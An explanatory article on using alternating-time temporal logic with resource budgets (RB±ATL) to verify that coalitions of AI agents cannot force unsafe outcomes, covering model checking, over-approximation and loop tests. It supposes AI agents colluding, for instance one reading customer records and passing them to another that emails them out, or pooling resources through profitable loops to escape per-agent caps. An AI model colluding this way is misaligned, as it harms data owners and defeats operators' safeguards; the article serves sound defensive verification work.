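# Verifying that coalitions of resource-limited AI agents cannot force unsafe outcomes

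## Coalitions, strategies and what it means to force an outcome

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about, whatever everyone else does. Computer scientists developed it for systems where several parties act at once, such as a railway crossing with a train and a gate controller. They use algorithms to check whether an ATL statement is true of a particular system. Later versions give the group a budget of money, energy or computing time. The statements that matter for safety are mostly about what a group cannot do. Someone who runs a set of AI agents would like to know that no group of them, within its limits, has a plan that forces an unsafe state.

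A coalition of agents may be able to force an unsafe outcome even if each agent is harmless on its own. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while a second can send e-mail but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first agent passes the records to the second.

Testing does not settle the question either, because a test run shows only what happened under the plans the agents followed, and a coalition could have followed many others. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. With ten states, there are about 10^30 plans that assign a joint action to each state. One run that ends badly proves that a bad ending is possible, but a thousand runs that end safely leave nearly all of those plans untried.

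### A model with two robots

The formal treatment starts from the concurrent game structure, a model from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002). It has a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, a list of the facts true in each state, and at least one available action for each agent in each state. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, and a transition function gives exactly one next state for each state and joint action (one action per agent). Nothing else changes the state, so if the environment matters, it is modelled as another agent.

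Jamroga and Bulling use a small example in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. The carriage starts at 0, and in each step each robot either pushes or waits. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one place clockwise (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 0). If only robot 2 pushes, it moves one place anticlockwise. If both push, the carriage stays put because the robots are equally strong. It also stays put if both wait. We can make this a safety problem by treating position 1 as unsafe, say because the track there is broken.

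A coalition is a set of agents that choose their actions by one joint plan. It may contain one agent, several, all of them or, as a useful limiting case, none. A strategy for a coalition is a rule that gives its next joint action for every history of the system. Fixing a strategy usually leaves many possible runs, called its outcome set, because the agents outside the coalition can still do anything. If robot 1 always pushes, the outcome set includes the run in which robot 2 always waits and the carriage circles forever, the run in which robot 2 always pushes back and the carriage never moves, and every run in which robot 2 sometimes waits and sometimes pushes.

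A coalition can force an outcome if it has a strategy under which the outcome occurs in every run of the outcome set. Robot 1 cannot force the carriage onto position 1 alone. If it pushes, robot 2 may push back, and if it waits, the carriage stays at 0 or goes to 2. Robot 2 cannot force this outcome alone either. Together they can force it in one step if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits.

### Writing it down

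ATL writes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for "coalition A has a strategy such that, in every run of its outcome set". A temporal operator follows and says what happens in those runs:

- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every point before it.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later point. This is shorthand for "true U p".

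The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe means that coalition A has a joint plan under which the system eventually reaches an unsafe state, whatever the agents outside A do. Its negation, ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, is a safety claim, which we call the cannot-force claim. It means that for every plan A might adopt, the other agents have at least one way of behaving under which the system never becomes unsafe. At position 0 in the carriage model, the cannot-force claim is true of each robot alone but false of the pair.

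Later logics have kept the same underlying condition, that the coalition has some joint action that achieves the outcome whatever the other agents choose. *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) changes how the logic describes states but leaves this clause unchanged. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2018) marks a coalition's budget with a superscript, so ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩ refers to coalition A with budget b. Plain ATL is the case in which b is infinite.

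### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a model. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, the standard algorithm of Alur and colleagues is short and never enumerates strategies. It starts from the unsafe states and works backwards using a single operation, Pre(A, Z), which returns the set of states in which A has a joint action that leads into the set Z whatever the others choose. Control theorists call these states controllable predecessors (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008, *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*).

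1. Let Z₀ be the set of unsafe states.
2. Let Zᵢ₊₁ be Zᵢ together with Pre(A, Zᵢ).
3. Stop when a round adds nothing new. Coalition A can force the unsafe outcome from the states in the final set, and from no others.

The procedure must stop, because the model has finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one. The final set contains exactly the states from which the coalition can force an unsafe outcome. From a state that joined in round i, the coalition can force one within i steps by taking the joint action that caused the state to be added, which leads to a state from an earlier round, and repeating. This strategy depends only on the current state, so in plain ATL a coalition gains nothing by remembering the past. From a state that never joined, the other agents have a reply to every joint action of the coalition that keeps the system outside the set. By choosing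 such a reply at every step, they can avoid the unsafe states forever.

In the notation of Laroussinie and colleagues, the final set is the least solution Z of the equation Z = unsafe ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z.

For robot 1 alone, the starting set is {1} and the candidates are positions 0 and 2. The result of each action depends on robot 2. At 0, pushing leads to 1 or 0, and waiting leads to 0 or 2. At 2, pushing leads to 0 or 2, and waiting leads to 2 or 1. No action leads only into {1}, so the first round adds nothing, position 0 stays outside the set, and the cannot-force claim holds. When both robots are in the coalition, no other robot can change the result of their actions. Position 0 joins the set because robot 1 can push while robot 2 waits, and position 2 joins because robot 2 can push while robot 1 waits. The set now covers the whole track, so the claim fails, and the joint actions that added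 these positions are the dangerous plan.

The railway crossing example of Alur and colleagues shows how the set of states from which a coalition can force an outcome grows and then stops growing. A train outside the gate can stay where it is or request entry. The controller can grant the request, refuse it or delay. A train with a permit can enter or give the permit up. If the outcome to rule out is "train in the gate" and the coalition is the train alone, the state in which the train holds a permit joins the set at once, since entering is the train's own choice. The state in which the controller considers a request does not join, because the controller may refuse, so the state before the request cannot join either. The train can therefore force its way in once it holds a permit, but not before. For someone designing safeguards, the final set is more useful than a bare yes or no because it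 shows the step after which it is too late to stop the coalition.

### Forcing, happening and wanting

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome, that the outcome cannot happen, and that the coalition does not want it.

"It cannot happen" is the much stronger of the first two claims. In ATL it is the cannot-force claim for the coalition of all agents, ¬⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩F unsafe. Jamroga and Bulling note that this is equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬unsafe, which means that every run stays safe whatever the agents do. The carriage model fails this condition although neither robot can force the accident. If robot 1 pushes while robot 2 happens to be idle, the carriage ends up on the broken track without any conspiracy. A cannot-force claim protects people only if somebody outside the coalition would actually make the blocking move.

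The railway crossing is a clearer example of this. Alur and colleagues add the assumption that a controller who receives endless requests will eventually grant one. The train can then force its way in by asking again after each refusal. This assumption about the controller makes a true safety claim false, even though nothing about the train has changed.

Even if A cannot force an outcome, the remaining agents may be unable to prevent it. In the carriage model, robot 2 can keep the carriage off position 1 for good by pushing whenever the carriage is at 0 and waiting whenever it is at 2. But suppose robot 1's goal is for the carriage to be at 0 after the first step. Robot 1 cannot force this, since robot 2 may do the opposite of whatever it does, and robot 2 cannot prevent it, since robot 1 may do the same as robot 2. Each would need to see the other's choice first, but they choose simultaneously.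 (A robot that tosses a coin would succeed half the time, which plain ATL does not count as forcing.) In models where agents take turns, the remaining agents can always prevent what A cannot force. Where agents act simultaneously, an operator who relies on guard agents should check a stronger formula, ⟨⟨guards⟩⟩G ¬unsafe, which is true if the guards have a strategy that keeps the system safe.

A game structure does not represent agents' goals or preferences. This is a large part of the method's appeal for AI, where an agent's aims are hard to establish, because a claim that a coalition cannot force an outcome holds whether its agents are obedient, faulty or hostile. But it also means that a failed check, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe is true, shows only that a dangerous plan exists. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents would find the plan and follow it.

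### Models that err on the coalition's side

A proof that a coalition cannot force an outcome is about a model, and every model leaves things out. For the proof to hold for the real system, the model must be an over-approximation, meaning that it gives the coalition at least as much power as it really has. If the model includes an action that robot 1 lacks and the check still finds no plan, then the real coalition has no plan either. But if the model omits an action that robot 1 does have, such as a harder push that overpowers robot 2, the proof doesn't rule out plans that use that action. This guarantee matters less when the check finds a dangerous plan, because that plan can be tried on the real system, but no such trial can confirm that no plan exists.

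The second half of the requirement, which is easier to miss, is that the model must not give the agents outside the coalition more power than they have. Suppose robot 2's motor is dead, so that it can only wait. Robot 1 can then force the carriage onto position 1 in a single step. The original model would still yield a proof of safety, because it wrongly assumes that robot 2 can push.

In ordinary verification, a model that includes every real behaviour is enough to show that something cannot happen, and extra behaviour by anyone does no harm. The same approach can mislead when the question is what a coalition can force. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) contrasts the two cases for two-player games. Increasing both players' power yields a model that covers all behaviours of the original, whereas preserving what one player can force requires increasing that player's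 power and decreasing the opponent's, a relation known as alternating simulation. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan observe in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* that such a model is good for only one side's strategies, and they propose models that keep an upper and a lower estimate for each player.

Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, extend the idea to game structures with many agents. Their simplified models merge similar states and keep two lists of actions and transitions, "may" for those the real system might have and "must" for those it certainly has. The check reports that no suitable strategy exists only if every strategy built from "may" actions can fail through "must" transitions alone. It reports that a strategy exists only if one built from "must" actions succeeds on every run the "may"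 transitions allow. Otherwise the answer is "undefined". Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every definite answer also holds in the original model.

If a model gives the coalition powers it does not really have, the check may raise a false alarm by finding a plan that depends on them. *Counterexample-guided Control*, by Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, uses such false alarms to refine the model. Its method starts with a coarse model, tests whether the plan it finds would work in the detailed model, and if not, adds detail where the plan failed.

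Ignoring a coalition's budget is a way to over-approximate what the coalition can force with little computation. A coalition that cannot force an outcome with unlimited resources cannot force it with any finite amount, and the algorithm of Alechina and colleagues uses this to rule out such cases early.

### How computer scientists grade the difficulty

The backward algorithm is fast on plain ATL. Alur and colleagues show that its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. But each new agent multiplies the number of joint actions, and therefore the number of transitions. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. Laroussinie and colleagues stress that the favourable bound holds only when the model's description lists every transition. A compact description of the same system makes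 the problem harder relative to the size of the input.

Richer logics cost more, and the literature grades the cost by complexity classes. Each class below contains the ones before it.

- P holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, as with plain ATL on a fully listed model.
- PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory.
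- EXPTIME allows time that grows exponentially, so that a slightly larger input can double the work.
- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory; when actions can both consume and produce resources without limit, checking ATL with budgets is at least this hard.
- 2EXPTIME allows time that grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is what ATL* needs, the extension of ATL that lets ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ govern arbitrary combinations of temporal operators.

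A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Undecidable problems lie outside all of these classes, because no algorithm can answer yes or no correctly on every input, however long it runs. ATL model checking becomes undecidable in general when agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. These classifications describe the hardest input of a given size, so a particular system may be far easier to check.

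## Adding budgets to the logic

Plain ATL treats actions as if they used no resources, so a coalition can take a resource-intensive action as often as any other. Real agents run out of money, battery charge or computing time. A coalition that could force an unsafe outcome with unlimited resources may be harmless with the resources it has, and plain ATL cannot express this difference. RB±ATL, a logic developed by Alechina and colleagues, specifies the resources each action uses and gives every coalition a budget. The "±" indicates that actions can produce resources as well as consume them.

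### What an action costs

The model is a concurrent game structure with a fixed list of resources and a cost for each action. Each cost is a vector of integers, one per resource. A positive number means the action consumes that resource, and a negative number means the action produces it. An action with cost (−2, 1) produces two units of the first resource and consumes one unit of the second. Some papers use the opposite signs. An action's cost can depend on the state and the agent, but not on what the other agents do in the same step.

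In every state, every agent also has an idle action that uses no resources. The system may still change while an agent idles, because the others may act.

The cost of a coalition's joint action is the sum of its members' costs. If σₐ is the action of agent a, and c(s, a, σₐ) is what that action costs in state s, then

cost_A(s, σ) = Σ c(s, a, σₐ), summed over the agents a in A.

This sum excludes agents outside the coalition. Their actions are always available and use none of the coalition's budget, as if the outsiders had unlimited resources. This assumption can overstate how well the agents meant to block the coalition can do so, since a real guard can run out of energy too.

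Because the costs are added, one member's production cancels another's consumption within the same step. *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents* (Alechina, 2015) gives an example in which two sensors must detect a bad event. Watching uses one unit of energy and charging produces one. With a budget of zero, the pair can still detect the event every time, because one sensor watches while the other charges, and the joint cost is 1 − 1 = 0.

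Agents' use of money or processor-hours can be added together, but Alechina points out that time is different. Two agents who each work for an hour in parallel use two processor-hours, but the deadline is only one hour closer. A model that counts two hours against the deadline underestimates what the coalition can do, so it is safer to include a clock in the model's states.

### Staying within budget at every step

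A budget b is a vector with one entry per resource. Each entry is a whole number or ∞, and an entry of ∞ means that the resource does not limit the coalition. Adding b to the plain ATL formula gives ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩F unsafe, which is true if coalition A has a strategy that forces the unsafe outcome and stays within b. Formulas with X, G and U take a budget in the same way.

"Stays within b" has an exact definition. Take a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of a strategy, and let σⱼ be the joint action that the strategy prescribes after the states s₀ to sⱼ. The run is within budget if, for every i ≥ 0,

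cost_A(s₀, σ₀) + cost_A(s₁, σ₁) + … + cost_A(sᵢ, σᵢ) ≤ b,

where ≤ must hold for each resource separately. The strategy is within budget if all of its runs are, including those in which the outsiders make things as expensive as they can.

The budget is like a bank balance that starts at b and must never go below zero. Suppose a coalition has 3 units of money and two actions, one that costs 5 and one that earns 4, for a net cost of 1. If the coalition earns first, its balance goes from 3 to 7 to 2, and the plan is allowed. If it spends first, its balance falls to −2, and the plan is not allowed, even though the later income would have covered the shortfall. Alechina and colleagues chose this rule over limiting only a run's total cost.

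The rule is realistic for a battery or a prepaid account. It is less realistic for an agent billed at the end of the month, because that agent can spend first and earn later. The budget in the model must then include the credit limit, or the proof will cover a coalition with less to spend than the real one.

The cannot-force claim ¬⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩F unsafe now means that, for every plan of the coalition, either some run of the plan exceeds the budget or the outsiders can keep the system safe.

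The idle action keeps the definition simple. Runs are infinite, so without it a coalition might have to keep consuming resources forever, even after reaching its goal. If agents can idle, the coalition needs only a finite plan within its budget, after which all its members idle. Whether agents can idle also affects whether an algorithm can decide such formulas.

### Two agents and a profitable loop

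Alechina and colleagues illustrate the logic with a small model of two agents and two resources, r₁ and r₂. It has a start state, a middle state and a goal state, which we can treat as unsafe. Three actions matter:

- α, by agent 1, leads from the start to the middle. It produces 2 units of r₁ and consumes 1 unit of r₂.
- β, by agent 2, leads from the middle back to the start. It consumes 1 unit of r₁ and produces 1 unit of r₂.
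- γ, by agent 1, leads from the middle to the goal. It consumes 5 units of r₁.

Agent 1 can force the goal alone with a budget of (3, 1), meaning 3 units of r₁ and 1 unit of r₂. It performs α, which changes its balance from (3, 1) to (5, 0), and then γ, which leaves (0, 0). No smaller budget is enough. With (2, 1), agent 1 would reach the middle state with 4 units of r₁, too few to perform γ.

Both agents together can force the goal with only (0, 1):

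| Step | Action | State afterwards | Balance of r₁ | Balance of r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | agent 1: α | middle | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | agent 2: β | start | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | agent 1: α | middle | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | agent 2: β | start | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | agent 1: α | middle | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | agent 2: β | start | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | agent 1: α | middle | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | agent 1: γ | goal | 0 | 0 |

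(Alechina and colleagues speak of going through the loop four times. Three complete loops and a fourth α are enough.)

Agent 1 turns one unit of r₂ into two units of r₁, and agent 2 turns one unit of r₁ back into one unit of r₂. One trip round the loop therefore has a total cost of (−2, 1) + (1, −1) = (−1, 0), which means the pair gains one unit of r₁ and its supply of r₂ is unchanged. Neither agent can do this alone. If agent 2 is outside the coalition, agent 1 cannot rely on it to perform β, and even if it did, the unit of r₂ it produced would not count towards agent 1's balance.

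Suppose someone checks each agent separately with a budget of (0, 1). Agent 1 cannot force the goal, because γ requires more resources than the budget allows. Agent 2 cannot either, because it has no action that leads there. Yet together they can force it with the same budget. A rule capping any two agents' combined resources at that amount would therefore not have caught the problem.

Making the dangerous action require more resources does not help much either once the coalition has a loop that produces more resources than it consumes. If γ required 500 units instead of 5, agent 1 alone, with one unit of r₂, would need to start with 498 units of r₁. The pair would still need only (0, 1). The higher requirement would just delay them, from 8 steps to 998, which may give somebody time to notice.

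The example also shows that a coalition with a budget may need to remember the past, which it never has to do in plain ATL. The pair visits the middle state four times, performing β on the first three visits and γ on the fourth. A strategy that always performed the same action in that state would either loop forever or attempt γ without enough resources. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* that RB±ATL may require strategies that use the history for this reason.

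### Which coalitions and budgets need checking

With many agents and several resources, there are too many combinations of coalition and budget to check. Two facts about RB±ATL make most of these checks unnecessary.

**A larger budget never removes an ability.** Let b′ be at least as large as b in every resource. If a strategy's accumulated resource use stays within b at every step, it also stays within b′, so the same strategy still works with b′.

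**Adding agents to a coalition never removes an ability.** Suppose coalition A can force an outcome with budget b, and coalition B contains all of A plus some other agents. B can force the same outcome with the same budget by having A's members follow their original strategy while the added agents idle. Idling uses no resources, and A's strategy works whatever the other agents do, including idle. *The virtues of idleness* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2017) calls this property coalition monotonicity.

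If coalition B cannot force the unsafe outcome with budget b′, then no subset of B can force it with b′ or less. It is therefore enough to check the largest coalitions that might form, each with the largest budget it might have.

Suppose an operator runs ten agents, each with its own budget, and is confident that no more than three would collude. Of the 175 coalitions of one, two or three agents, the operator needs to check only the 120 with exactly three, giving each coalition the sum of its members' budgets. If the operator is not confident of any such limit, a single check of all ten agents covers every case. That check is the most likely to fail, because no agent is left outside the coalition to block it.

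When there are several resources, there may be no single largest budget. A budget of (2, 5) is neither larger nor smaller than (3, 1), so a proof for one does not apply to the other. An operator who expects either must check both, or check (3, 5), which covers them.

The opposite holds for the guards' formula, which becomes ⟨⟨guards^b⟩⟩G ¬unsafe with a budget. We want the guards to have this ability, so the check should use the smallest set of guards certain to be on duty and the smallest budget they are certain to have.

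The second fact depends on the idle action using no resources. An agent that uses energy just by being switched on has no such action, and a coalition that adds this agent must also supply its energy. A model may still let coalition members idle without using resources, since any error would overstate the coalition's power, but it must not give outsiders an idle action they do not have.

### Pooled, shared and private budgets

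RB±ATL gives the coalition a single budget and does not record which member holds what. *The virtues of idleness* compares this arrangement with two others from the literature.

With a **pooled budget**, as in RB±ATL, one member's surplus makes up for another's shortage, and nobody has to decide how to divide what the coalition produces.

With **agreed shares**, the model keeps a separate record of each agent's endowment, which is the amount of each resource it holds. Bulling and Farwer give the detailed rules in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*. When a joint action consumes resources, the members' contributions must add up to the total consumption. Members can help cover each other's consumption, but none can contribute more than it has. Any resources an action produces go to the agent that performed it, and only after the members have covered the consumption.

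With **private budgets**, the version that *The virtues of idleness* uses for its results, each agent can use only its own budget for its actions.

Suppose a dangerous action costs agent 1 five units of money, and agent 1 has three units while agent 2 has two. The agents can afford the action with a pooled budget of five, or with agreed shares where agent 1 contributes three and agent 2 contributes two. With private budgets, agent 1 cannot perform it. Now suppose neither agent has any money, but agent 2 can earn five units in the same step. The action is then possible only with a pooled budget, because the other two versions don't allow income to cover spending in the same step.

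A pooled budget is the natural choice for agents that can pay one another. Money and prepaid credit usually move between accounts quickly and at little cost, so only the coalition's total matters. If a model gives these agents private budgets and leaves out the payments, it understates what the coalition can do, and an unsafe system could pass verification. Payments can be modelled explicitly by letting one agent spend a unit to move the system to a state where another agent can collect a unit. But this adds states for every possible payment, which a pooled budget avoids.

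The pooled budget is also the cautious choice when it is unclear whether agents can transfer resources. If every member can cover its own resource use at every step, the sum of their balances never goes below zero, so any plan that works with private budgets also works with a pooled budget equal to their sum. The same is true of plans that work with agreed shares. Therefore, if a coalition cannot force an outcome with a pooled budget, it cannot force that outcome with private budgets or agreed shares either.

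This caution causes false alarms. Alechina remarks that pooling is not natural for sensor networks, where a node with an empty battery cannot run on its neighbour's charge. In the two-sensor example, the pair has no energy and detects every event only because the model lets one sensor use the energy the other is producing at that moment.

Even a pooled budget can leave out income from outside the coalition, because in RB±ATL no outsider's action adds to the coalition's balance. If a customer might pay the agents, or an agent might trick someone into a transfer, the model needs to give a coalition member a collecting action that produces the money. Without that action, the check covers a coalition limited to its budget and what its own members produce.

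### The family of resource logics

The earliest of these logics dealt only with consumption. In 2009 Alechina, Logan and two colleagues published *A Logic for Coalitions with Bounded Resources*, which introduced resource-bounded coalition logic (RBCL). Coalition logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next". *The virtues of idleness* reports that RBCL was mainly meant to model reasoners with limited resources, although the framework suits any kind of action. In the same year the same group published a logic for coalitional resource games, *Expressing properties of coalitional ability under resource bounds*. Wooldridge and Dunne had introduced these games, in which agents pool their resources to reach goals. In 2010 RB-ATL extended RBCL to all of ATL's temporal operators.

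If actions can only consume resources, each costly action reduces the coalition's remaining budget, so a profitable loop is impossible. This assumption is reasonable for agents with a fixed allowance of computing time that nobody can top up. For agents that can earn money, sell what they make or get refunds, it leaves out the kind of plan that made the pair in the example dangerous.

Bulling and Farwer introduced actions that can produce resources as well as consume them. *Expressing Properties of Resource-Bounded Systems* presents their resource-bounded tree logic, RTL, which deals with a single agent. Its basic formula means that some run with a given property is feasible with a given stock of resources. In RTL, the agent must have the resources an action consumes before it can act, even if the action returns all of them. In RB±ATL, an action has only one number per resource, so consuming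 five units and returning all five would count as zero. To represent the need for those five units, the model must split the action into two steps, one that consumes them and one that returns them. The 2018 paper by Alechina and colleagues studies a tree logic called RBTL and proves that model checking is decidable for both RBTL and its extension RBTL*, which allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators.

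Bulling and Farwer's resource agent logic (RAL) has many agents, and its formulas can limit the resources of outsiders as well as those of the coalition. It can also carry a budget over from one part of a formula to the next, whereas RB±ATL always starts each part with a fresh budget. In an example from *The virtues of idleness*, a robot needs up to 4 units of energy to reach a position from which it can send data, and 1 more unit to start a cycle of sending and recharging. If the robot has to use what it has left, it needs 5 units at the start. If the second part of the formula gives it a fresh unit, 4 are enough. Carrying a budget over makes no difference to a simple cannot-force claim, which contains only one budget, but it matters for statements about what a coalition could still do after an earlier phase.

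RAL is so general that no algorithm can model-check most of its variants. Bulling and Farwer, who showed this, found that the cause is unlimited production. Priced RB-ATL avoids the problem by limiting how much agents can produce. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (Della Monica, Napoli and Parente, 2013) describes a market where all agents, inside and outside the coalition, get resources and can return them. Each agent has private money, and prices can rise as a resource becomes scarce. Outsiders have as much money as they need but cannot buy what the market has run out of. Della Monica and colleagues object that RB-ATL lets outsiders consume without limit because it does not track their use. Priced RB-ATL seems a better fit for agents that compete for the same pool of processors, whereas RB±ATL is closer to a coalition with its own account.

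QATL*, which Bulling and Goranko introduced in 2013, is even more general. It combines ATL* with numerical payoffs that the players accumulate. Model checking for QATL* is undecidable even for formulas without nested strategy operators.

| Logic | Year | Can actions produce resources? | Whose resources count? | Is model checking decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource-bounded coalition logic (RBCL) | 2009 | No | The coalition's, pooled | Yes |
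| RB-ATL | 2010 | No | The coalition's, pooled | Yes |
| Resource-bounded tree logics (RTL, RBTL) | 2010 | Yes | Those of a single agent | Yes |
| Resource agent logic (RAL) | 2010 | Yes | The coalition's and, if wanted, the outsiders' | Not in general; yes if production is bounded |
| Priced RB-ATL | 2011 | Yes, up to a fixed limit | A market that all agents share, plus the coalition's private money | Yes |
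| QATL* | 2013 | Yes, as payoffs | Each player's | Not in general |
| RB±ATL | 2014 | Yes, without limit | The coalition's, pooled | Yes |

RB±ATL is close to a restricted form of RAL that limits only the coalition's resources, gives each strategy operator a fresh budget and always provides an idle action. *The virtues of idleness* shows that this form needs all three restrictions to be decidable. It also identifies a larger decidable part of RAL, in which agents have private budgets and can carry over what they have left. That part does not allow a strategy operator under a negation, so it excludes cannot-force claims, which have the form ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe. A single claim can still be verified by checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe with the given endowments and reversing the answer.

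## How the check is computed, and how it finds the smallest dangerous budget

The backward algorithm for plain ATL records only states. This is not enough once the coalition has a budget, because a state may be dangerous if the coalition arrives with five units of money and harmless if it arrives with four. Alechina, Logan and colleagues solved this in *Decidable Model-Checking for a Resource Logic with Production of Resources* (2014) with a search that runs forwards from the starting state and tracks the coalition's remaining resources. This was the first such algorithm for a logic in which several agents can both consume and produce resources without limit.

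### One node at a time

The search builds a tree. Each node holds a state of the model, the coalition's balance of each resource, and the path of nodes that led there. The first node holds the starting state, the full budget b and an empty path.

To check ⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩F unsafe, the search does the following at each node:

1. List the joint actions that coalition A can afford, meaning those whose cost does not exceed the balance of any resource.
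2. Pick one of them and list every state it may lead to, given all the possible replies of the agents outside A.
3. Create a node for each of those states, with the cost of the joint action subtracted from the balance, and search from each new node in the same way.
4. If all the new nodes succeed, this node succeeds too. If one of them fails, pick another joint action. If no joint action is left, this node fails.

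Computer scientists call this an and-or search. The coalition needs only one joint action that works (the "or"), but that action must work against every possible reply (the "and").

The "and" follows from the definition of forcing, which requires a joint action to succeed against every reply. The search can therefore reject a joint action as soon as it fails against one reply, and skip the remaining replies. The replies affect only the next state, not the coalition's balance.

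### Rules for loops

This procedure alone might never stop. If everyone idles, the system stays in the same state forever, and a loop that produces more resources than it uses brings the coalition back to the same state with a higher balance each time. The search therefore runs five tests on each new node, in this order, before listing any actions. The list follows the later version by Alechina and colleagues.

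1. **Hopeless state.** If the coalition could not force the outcome from this state even with unlimited resources, the node fails. The plain ATL algorithm works this out for every state in advance.
2. **Loop without gain.** If the path already contains the same state with at least as much of every resource, the node fails.
3. **Loop with gain.** If the path already contains the same state with less of some resource and no more of any other, the search sets each resource that has grown to ∞.
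4. **Unsafe state.** If the state is unsafe, the node succeeds.
5. **Unlimited resources.** If every resource now stands at ∞, the node succeeds, because the first test has shown that unlimited resources are enough.

The second test is safe because, at the earlier visit, the coalition could already have done anything it can do now, with at least as many resources and in fewer steps. The third test is a shortcut. If a loop gains one unit, the coalition can repeat it a thousand times to gain a thousand, so ∞ stands for "as much as the rest of the plan will need".

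Alechina and colleagues prove that this shortcut is sound even if outsiders play along with the loop once and then do something else. If the outsiders reply differently during a repetition, the system moves to a state that the search has already examined as another reply to the same joint action. The search succeeds only if the coalition can also win from that state, and the coalition now arrives there with at least as many resources as it had the first time.

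A loop that gains one resource and loses another triggers neither loop test, so the search may repeat it many times. The 2014 paper suggests that systems without such mixed loops may allow faster algorithms.

### The two-agent example, traced

In the example from the previous section, the pair starts with the budget (0, 1). Action α turns one unit of r₂ into two units of r₁, β turns one unit of r₁ back into one unit of r₂, and γ uses five units of r₁ to reach the unsafe goal. The successful branch of the search has only five nodes:

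| Node | Action before it | State | Balance (r₁, r₂) | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | start | (0, 1) | Carry on |
| 2 | agent 1: α | middle | (2, 0) | Carry on; the pair cannot afford γ |
| 3 | agent 2: β | start | (1, 1), which becomes (∞, 1) | Same state as node 1, with more r₁ |
| 4 | agent 1: α | middle | (∞, 0) | Carry on; the pair can now afford γ |
| 5 | agent 1: γ | goal | (∞, 0) | Unsafe state, so the search succeeds |

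The table leaves out the side branches, which all end immediately. Whenever both agents idle, the state and the balance stay the same, so the second test rejects the new node. Performing β at node 4 leads back to the start with (∞, 1), as it does at node 3, so the second test rejects the resulting node too.

The tree does not record how many times to repeat the loop, but that number is the amount still missing divided by the gain per round, rounded up. Action γ needs five units of r₁ and the α before it supplies two, so the pair must leave the start with three. After one round it has one, and each further round adds one, so it needs (3 − 1)/1 = 2 more rounds. This gives the eight-step plan from the previous section. Even if γ used 500 units, the search would need only these five nodes.

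If the pair instead starts with 1,000 units of r₁ and none of r₂, it can only idle, because action α uses a unit of r₂. Idling leads to the same state with the same balance, which the second test rejects. No other joint action is left, so the search fails after two nodes.

A search for agent 1 alone shows how an agent outside the coalition can make the search fail. With a budget of (2, 1), agent 1 reaches the middle state one unit short of what γ uses, so it can only idle there. If agent 2 also idles, nothing changes, and the second test rejects the node. That reply alone rules out idling, whatever would have happened if agent 2 had performed β, so the search fails.

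### What a failed search proves

If the search fails, the coalition has no strategy within its budget that forces the unsafe outcome, so the cannot-force claim is true in the model. This holds even though the search never looks at most strategies. It skips every strategy that goes round a loop without gaining anything, but if such a strategy forces the unsafe outcome, removing the loop leaves a shorter strategy that also forces it. Alechina and colleagues call a strategy with no such loops "economical". They show that a coalition with any successful strategy also has an economical one, and that a failed search rules out all the economical ones.

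Anyone who has to rely on the result would benefit from a second program that can confirm it independently of the first. A successful search produces a tree that amounts to a strategy, which a checker can replay. Alechina and colleagues describe this tree in detail but describe no equivalent record for a failed search, though one is easy to construct. At each node, the record would list, for every joint action within the budget, one reply that defeats it. At the end of each branch, it would list the test that rejected the node. The checker would have to confirm that the record covers every joint action within the budget, since a missing one could hide a dangerous plan, and rerun the plain ATL algorithm to confirm the hopeless states. For the pair with (1000, 0), the record has two nodes, but for a large model it could be enormous. The computation of minimal budgets produces a more compact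 kind of evidence, described below.

### The test for "always"

The guards' formula, ⟨⟨guards^b⟩⟩G ¬unsafe, needs different loop tests. The guards must keep the system safe forever, so the search succeeds by finding a loop they can repeat indefinitely without running out of resources, rather than by reaching a particular state.

The first test is the same as before. Then, if the path already contains the same state with at least as much of every resource and more of at least one, the guards have lost something on the way round and the node fails. If the path contains the same state with no more of any resource, the guards have lost nothing and the node succeeds. The search never sets a resource to ∞. Returning to a state with exactly the same balance therefore counts as failure when the aim is to reach something and as success when the aim is to maintain something. (The 2014 version rejected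 a loop only if it had reduced every resource. The later version also rejects loops that reduce some resources and leave the rest unchanged.)

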